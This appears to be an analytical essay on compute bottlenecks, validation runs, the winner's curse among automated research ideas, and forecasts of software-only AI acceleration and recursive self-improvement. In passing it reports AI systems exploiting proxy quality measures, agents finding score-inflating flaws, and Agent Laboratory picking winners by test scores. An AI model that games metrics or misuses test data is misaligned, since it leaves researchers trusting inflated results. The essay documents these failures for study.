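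Whether an idea needs its own validation run depends on how early in the final run a failure would show. Suppose a validation run uses a tenth as much compute as the final run. If a bad idea would waste the whole final run, validating it first saves compute on average whenever the laboratory is less than 90% confident that the idea works. But if the failure would show after 5% of the final run and the team could restart without the idea, skipping the validation run uses less compute at any level of confidence.

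SmolLM3 had a failure of this kind, caused by a bug rather than a bad idea. The team restarted the main run after 1 trillion of its 11 trillion tokens because about half the weights had started with wrong values. The restart and debugging took 46,080 GPU-hours, a sixth as much as the main run. The loss curve had looked normal, but the team compared the model's test scores with those of saved versions of a smaller predecessor and saw that they were lower than expected. Bergsma and colleagues found a numerical fault in a 1.8-billion-parameter run well before the loss started to rise, by looking for departures from the common curve.

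Teams also have to recognise false alarms. An OpenAI team member quoted in *GPT 4.5* estimated that about half of the moments when the run looked really bad turned out to be fine. Some failures stay hidden until late, such as MiniMax's weakness in multi-hop reasoning, which would not have shown in a loss curve. A late failure at the frontier also wastes far more than compute, since GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and, as one of them put it, "almost all of OpenAI's effort".

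### When thousands of ideas compete

Automated researchers can produce far more candidates than a laboratory can test at scale, so it will have to pick those with the best small-scale scores. If J useless ideas have scores with mean μ and standard error s, the expected best score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] = \mu + s\,c_J$$

where c_J is about 1.5 for 10 ideas and 3.2 for 1,000. With a standard error of 5%, the best of 10 useless ideas will appear to give a gain of about 8%, and the best of 1,000 a gain of about 16%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Researchers often overlook it, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found when they examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions in a leading management journal. All but two used an evaluation method that is prone to it.

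Having more candidates still helps if some really are better than others, but it also exaggerates the winner's gain by more. Suppose true gains vary between ideas with a standard deviation of 2%, and the measurement error is still 5%. The winner among 10 will appear to give a gain of about 8%, but its true gain will be 1.1%. The winner among 1,000 will appear to give 17%, but its true gain will be 2.4%.

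Rare large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one program in a thousand has a bug that inflates its score by 30%. A team with 10 candidates will probably have none of these, but a team with 10,000 will have about ten, which may take most of the top places. Agents that keep revising their programs to raise a score make this worse, because they can find such flaws as they search. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI systems exploit stand-in measures of quality when optimizing for them.

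Some automated research systems also misuse their test data. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines how these systems choose among finished experiments. One of them, Agent Laboratory, picked the candidate with the best training and validation results 82.0% of the time under normal conditions, but 31.5% of the time when weaker candidates had better test scores. Once a system uses a test score to pick a winner, that score is no longer a fair estimate of the winner's quality.

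*The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a winning score comes from the idea rather than from the particular program that implements it. AI agents wrote five programs for each of four ideas on 18 classification tasks. The team picked the idea with the best average score, kept its best program, and had other agents implement the same idea from scratch twelve times. On separate data, the kept programs beat the baseline by 0.48 percentage points in one setup and 0.80 in another, while the new implementations beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks accounted for most of this gap, and on the typical task it was close to zero. The tasks used small tables of data, so the results are weak evidence about language models. But a laboratory that moves an idea from a small model to a large one often has to implement it again, and could lose part of the gain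 in the same way.

Retesting the top-ranked ideas corrects much of this bias. A laboratory could retest the top 50 of 1,000 ideas 25 times each, which would reduce a 5% standard error to 1%. If each small run uses a ten-thousandth of the compute of a large one, the retests would together use an eighth of the compute of a large run. However, rerunning the same program removes only random noise. In most of the programs that Ning and colleagues tested, accuracy did not change between random seeds, so only a new implementation of the same idea could show that the original program had been unusually good.

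A stricter standard for adopting ideas screens out more harmful ones but also some helpful ones. When Ning and colleagues added the option of keeping the baseline, the share of tasks on which the system adopted a harmful idea fell from 33.3% to 16.7% in one setup and from 22.2% to 11.1% in the other. The system also rejected a helpful idea on 27.8% of tasks in the first setup and 16.7% in the second.

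### Which inputs matter most

For filtering, the base rate of good ideas and the forecaster's ability to reject bad ones matter most. Starting from 3.25 runs per success, doubling the base rate to 20% reduces the number of runs to 2.0, and halving the share of bad ideas that the forecaster recommends reduces it to 2.1. Raising the share of good ideas that the forecaster recommends from 80% to 90% reduces it only to 3.0. If automated researchers produce many more ideas of lower average quality, the base rate will fall, and their forecasts will have to improve to keep the number of runs per success from rising.

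Whether a laboratory can safely skip tests also depends on how damaging a forecaster's errors are and whether they tend to occur together. A laboratory could reasonably trust a forecaster that is right 95% of the time if its mistakes are unrelated and show up early in the final run, but the same accuracy would be much riskier if the mistakes occurred together and appeared only at the end. A laboratory can estimate a forecaster's average accuracy from its past experiments, but it needs results from many large runs to learn how often the predictions fail together at scale.

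## What this means for AI progress without more hardware

When a laboratory's stock of chips stops growing, a shortage of compute can slow its progress in two ways. It can limit discovery, because the laboratory may need large runs to find out which ideas work. It can also limit realisation, because the laboratory may know which idea works but lack the compute to get the full benefit.

Better prediction eases the discovery limit because it saves validation runs, but it can't ease the realisation limit. If a researcher in 2016 had somehow known how well transformers would perform at every scale, her laboratory could have adopted them at once. It would still have got only the gain available at the scale that 2016 hardware allowed.

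Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the realisation limit with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability C depends on the quality of the algorithms A and on training compute T:

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until T rises too. Real improvements don't stop so abruptly. The transformer was already useful in tiny models, but the largest part of its measured advantage came from growth in compute.

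A laboratory with fixed hardware can still get some of the gains that come with scale. OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its R&D compute in 2024, so a similar company could train with up to ten times as much compute if it gave up all other research. Under Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, a tenfold increase would multiply the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by 2.4, but the company could do this only once. Scale-invariant improvements also help. If a change makes both networks ten times as efficient, it has the same effect as ten times the compute, so the transformer's advantage also grows by a factor of 2.4. This assumes that the gains combine fully, which they often don't.

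If compute stayed fixed, researchers would also have more reason to look for methods that make the most of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field may have found methods suited to large runs because it expected runs to keep growing. Progress towards a modest fixed target can be fast: the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to better algorithms, but faster chips also shorten training, and any contribution from hardware would make the gain from algorithms smaller. Companies already have a good reason to improve small models, which cost less to serve, so it is unclear how much more they would find if they tried harder.

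### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists have a formula for the discovery limit. A production function gives the output that a combination of inputs produces, and Forethought applies a common one, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), to AI research:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Y is the speed of software progress, K is research compute and L is cognitive labour, human or automated. If K and L both equal 1 today, Y is also 1. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists often convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when σ is below 1 (ρ is negative).

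When ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, so speed can never exceed α^(1/ρ) times K. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Progress could then be at most 32 times as fast as it is today, however many researchers a laboratory added and however clever they were.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
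|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2x | 32x | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0x | 18x | 1,024x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8x | 10x | 32x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3x | 3.8x | 4x |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |

Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. An earlier Epoch AI post used −0.4, an estimate from American manufacturing, to argue that a software-only acceleration would soon fade. Forethought finds a ceiling below 10x implausible, since abundant researchers could run smaller experiments, design better ones, stop bad ones early and optimize every part of the system. It estimates that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

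It also gives good reasons to distrust the economic estimates. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Automated researchers might reorganise in days.

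The weight α matters as much as ρ. If a laboratory splits its budget to get the most research for its money, α equals compute's current share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would put α at about two thirds. With ρ at −0.2, this lowers the ceiling from 32x to 7.6x. At that α, someone who finds a ceiling below 10x implausible would have to believe that ρ is above about −0.18.

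### What laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, and compute prices from GPU rental rates. They took wages from company accounts where they could, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites.

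Compute became much cheaper relative to labour over those years, so the companies' response shows how readily they swap one for the other. Whitfill and Wu fitted

$$\ln\frac{K_{\text{res}}}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{r}$$

where K_res is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. They found a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When labour became 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee, so the two look like strong substitutes.

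They then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run:

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{res}}}{K_{\text{tra}}}$$

K_tra is the compute the company uses for training runs, and x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, experiments and labour are perfect complements, so more researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

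The reversal comes from how compute is priced. Over the decade, labour's share of research spending fell and compute's share rose. Compute also got cheaper per FLOP, and buyers spend a larger share on a good substitute when its price falls. But training runs grew faster than prices fell, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with staff.

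The second version can also explain why laboratories kept buying more compute. The CES formula treats both inputs alike, so if raw compute and labour were strong complements, a decade of rapid growth in compute per employee should have left laboratories with more compute than their staff could use. But if each experiment also had to grow, laboratories needed far more compute to run the same number of experiments.

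Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation. The regression in effect tests whether headcount fell when labour became relatively expensive, with training compute held fixed, so its high R² (0.98) means little.

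The first estimate is also fragile. With compute prices calculated differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, although the paper describes the results as qualitatively similar. A σ of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, and with equal weights that still allows progress to become roughly 300 times as fast.

To see why σ matters so much, suppose that algorithmic quality A improves according to

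$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}$$

where F is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress, and λ measures how much extra effort adds. If compute and labour are substitutes, explosive growth requires φ + λ to exceed 1, because better algorithms let the laboratory run more automated researchers on the same chips. If they are complements, F stops growing and φ alone has to exceed 1. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, for example, growth is explosive in the first case and not in the second. Whitfill and Wu think a φ above 1 unlikely, since a fixed team of humans could then produce explosive growth without any help from AI.

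In this model, better research judgment raises x. With ρ at −1 and equal weights, unlimited labour can only double the speed of research. But that limit is proportional to the number of experiments, so if researchers learned to rely on tests at a thousandth of full size instead of a tenth, it would rise a hundredfold, from a doubling to a 200-fold increase in speed. In practice x can't rise indefinitely, because very small tests can miss an effect and even a perfect filter leaves one large run per success. A single improvement in x would also increase speed only once, so for acceleration to continue, x would have to keep rising as AI systems improved.

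### Whether small experiments can take over

Forethought argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that experiments take less compute as algorithms improve. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. However, the number of runs at, say, 1% of the final run's size doesn't change under Whitfill and Wu's ratio, because the same improvement also makes the final run more effective. Testing an idea by reproducing GPT-4's abilities takes less compute every year, but that helps only if results at GPT-4's level still apply to the newest models.

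Forethought also points out that near-frontier runs became scarcer over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. Josephson, in his essay for the team that tested compute-dependent changes, answers that "small" experiments have grown too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that supports this, with training compute growing 4x to 5x a year since 2010. Even at 4x, ten years of growth multiplies compute by about a million, so a run at a thousandth of today's frontier uses about a thousand times as much compute as a frontier run did ten years ago. The past decade therefore shows that research can progress with fewer near-frontier runs, but not what would happen if experiments stopped growing.

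How much this matters depends on why bigger experiments helped. If researchers needed them only because the models they were developing kept getting larger, the experiments could stop growing once the models did. If bigger experiments helped because new methods start to work above a certain size, as is probably true of reinforcement learning on reasoning, a laboratory with fixed hardware would lose that source of discoveries.

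Forethought's broadest reply is that AI can improve as long as at least one route avoids the bottleneck. A laboratory might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, improve the software around a finished model, or use its models to generate better training data. If these routes are independent, progress would depend on the most promising one rather than on the scarcest input, as the CES formula assumes.

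This works only if the routes can replace each other, and Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which they can't. Suppose training has two necessary stages, each taking half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that stage's compute to almost nothing, the total falls only by half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until somebody improved the other stage. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

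Additional automated labour doesn't always bring more progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns diminished much more slowly for human contributors, whose labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. This was one heavily optimized task, and newer models may do better.

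### When the target stops moving

Fixed hardware would help prediction in one way, because the largest possible run would stop growing and a laboratory would mostly need predictions for a scale at which it had already trained models.

While frontier training compute grows 4x to 5x a year, a full-size run from two years ago is 16 to 25 times smaller than the current target. With fixed hardware, its results would still apply at the target scale. The laboratory would also know how its existing recipe performs at that scale, so it would have to extrapolate only the new recipe's performance. Over the years, it would collect full-size results that could train a human or automated forecaster. It would also meet fewer surprises from scaling up, such as Moonshot's unstable attention scores.

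However, if a small test uses a thousandth of the full run's compute, its results must be extrapolated across three orders of magnitude whether or not full runs are growing. New recipes could also create unfamiliar conditions without using more compute, for example by using far more experts or a different kind of data. The record of past runs would be most reliable for small changes to a familiar recipe, which are the easiest to predict anyway.

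Large runs also take time, no matter how quickly the researchers think. Forethought and Epoch AI both use five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year as a benchmark for an extreme acceleration. If each improvement were worth 1.2x and the gains multiplied fully, that would take 63 improvements. A laboratory that tested eight improvements in each full-size run, with each run lasting six weeks, would need eight runs, or 48 weeks. But almost every improvement would have to work the first time, and the runs could use up to about four fifths of an R&D budget divided like OpenAI's in 2024.

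Reliable tests at a tenth of the compute would take about four days on the same chips. Prediction would then shorten each round of research and save compute. But the laboratory would still have to find dozens of changes that improve results without a larger final run.

### Does scale dependence lower the odds?

Epoch AI's 2026 essay on software progress, which gives its author's own views, considers two corrections to earlier forecasts. Those forecasts assumed that software made training 3x as efficient each year. The author's best guess is now about 10x, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. The higher rate would make research effort look more productive and an acceleration more likely. But the forecasts also credited researchers with gains that may instead have come from running a few scale-dependent methods at ever larger scale.

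According to the essay, no existing model of a software-only acceleration explicitly treated larger training runs as a source of software progress. This gap hasn't fully closed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI labour can replace human labour, but leaves a full account of compute's roles in research to future work.

Epoch AI's author concludes that an acceleration is less likely than he thought before looking into it. An acceleration would require either methods with large enough gains at current scale or a great many scale-invariant methods, and he suspects that researchers would already have found these if they were easy to find. He doesn't rule it out, partly because better data and training tasks might escape the bottleneck. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. Forethought had put the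 chance of a similar increase without more hardware at 10% to 40%, so the two sides disagree less than their arguments suggest. Both estimates predate the models that now match or beat experts on TasteVal.

Forethought argues in its notes on scale-dependent algorithms that scale dependence could raise or lower the odds. The argument for lower odds is that past progress at constant compute was slower than it looked. Forethought reads Gundlach and colleagues' results as showing that efficiency doubled about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with about every 7 months when compute rose as it did historically.

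The case for raising them is that each increase in scale may make new improvements possible, in which case the past is a poor guide to how much remains to be found. An acceleration that began after training runs had reached 10³² FLOP might have many more improvements available than one that began at 10²⁷. Larger runs can also make up for weaker research judgment, because a scale-dependent improvement is easier to notice once the gain is big enough for even a clumsy version to beat a well-tuned baseline.

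The second argument depends on when the hardware stops growing. A laboratory with fixed chips could still search the pool that its last expansion opened, and thousands of automated researchers might find a lot there that people had missed, but the laboratory would open no new pools. The argument therefore raises the odds of an acceleration mainly if it follows a long hardware expansion, and raises them much less if it has to start from today's chips.

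### Faster-improving judgment in a forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn used their TasteVal results to revise two forecasts. One came from the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress. In that model, a "taste-only singularity" occurs when improvements in research judgment alone are enough to make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last.

The result depends on how fast judgment improves as models become more capable. Jaffe and Sherburn measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier on TasteVal has doubled every 4.6 ECI points, compared with every 15.7 points before. Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings for the model had assumed a doubling about every 8 points.

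| Result of 10,000 simulations | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 (2030.5) | late 2028 (2028.9) |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the recent trend continues and that judgment improves as much per ECI point in frontier research as it does on TasteVal. The second assumption is a large one because TasteVal uses one chip and gives quick, clear feedback. They also assume that the skills TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve at the same rate.

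The 95% interval for the new rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's original 8. The TasteVal data therefore don't show that his setting was wrong, although they make a faster rate more likely. A forecaster who doubts that the recent acceleration will last could choose a value closer to the older 15.7, which would presumably push the chance below 51%. The size of the change mostly shows how much the forecast depends on a quantity nobody has measured at large scale.

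### Is the feedback already self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI systems already improve research enough to keep progress accelerating without more compute or more people. Their condition has three parts:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon\times 6.5 > 1$$

Here g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. The middle term, ε, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The last number converts efficiency back into capability, since multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has historically added 6.5 points. Roughly, progress sustains itself if one extra point of capability leads to more than one further point.

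They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, so the first term is 1 and ε must exceed about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. In a survey about a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold benefit. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a benefit of 1.4x to 2x, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. But these are averages over the whole period, and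 the latest points probably add more than the earlier ones.

Jaffe and Sherburn point out that this calculation omits the compute that better judgment saves. If judgment doubles the value of experiments every 4.6 points, it adds about 0.151 per point, almost enough to meet the condition by itself. They then consider a fully automated laboratory, in which AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. Under those assumptions, progress would be self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the benefit of smarter AI researchers. But if a third of research spending still went to people, progress would not be self-sustaining anywhere in that range once experiments took more than about 30% of spending, a share that laboratories today probably exceed.

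These results all depend on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency has grown 10x a year, as Epoch AI's author guesses, and research effort still tripled, the threshold for ε falls from 0.15 to about 0.07. The estimated 9% per point would then already be enough. But part of the historical growth came from larger training runs, which a laboratory with fixed hardware would not have. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach's team for a rate of 1.5x a year at small scale. That rate leaves out most gains from data and post-training, so it may be too low, but it would raise the threshold to about 0.42. Even the full 0.151 from better judgment would then be only a little over a third of the threshold.
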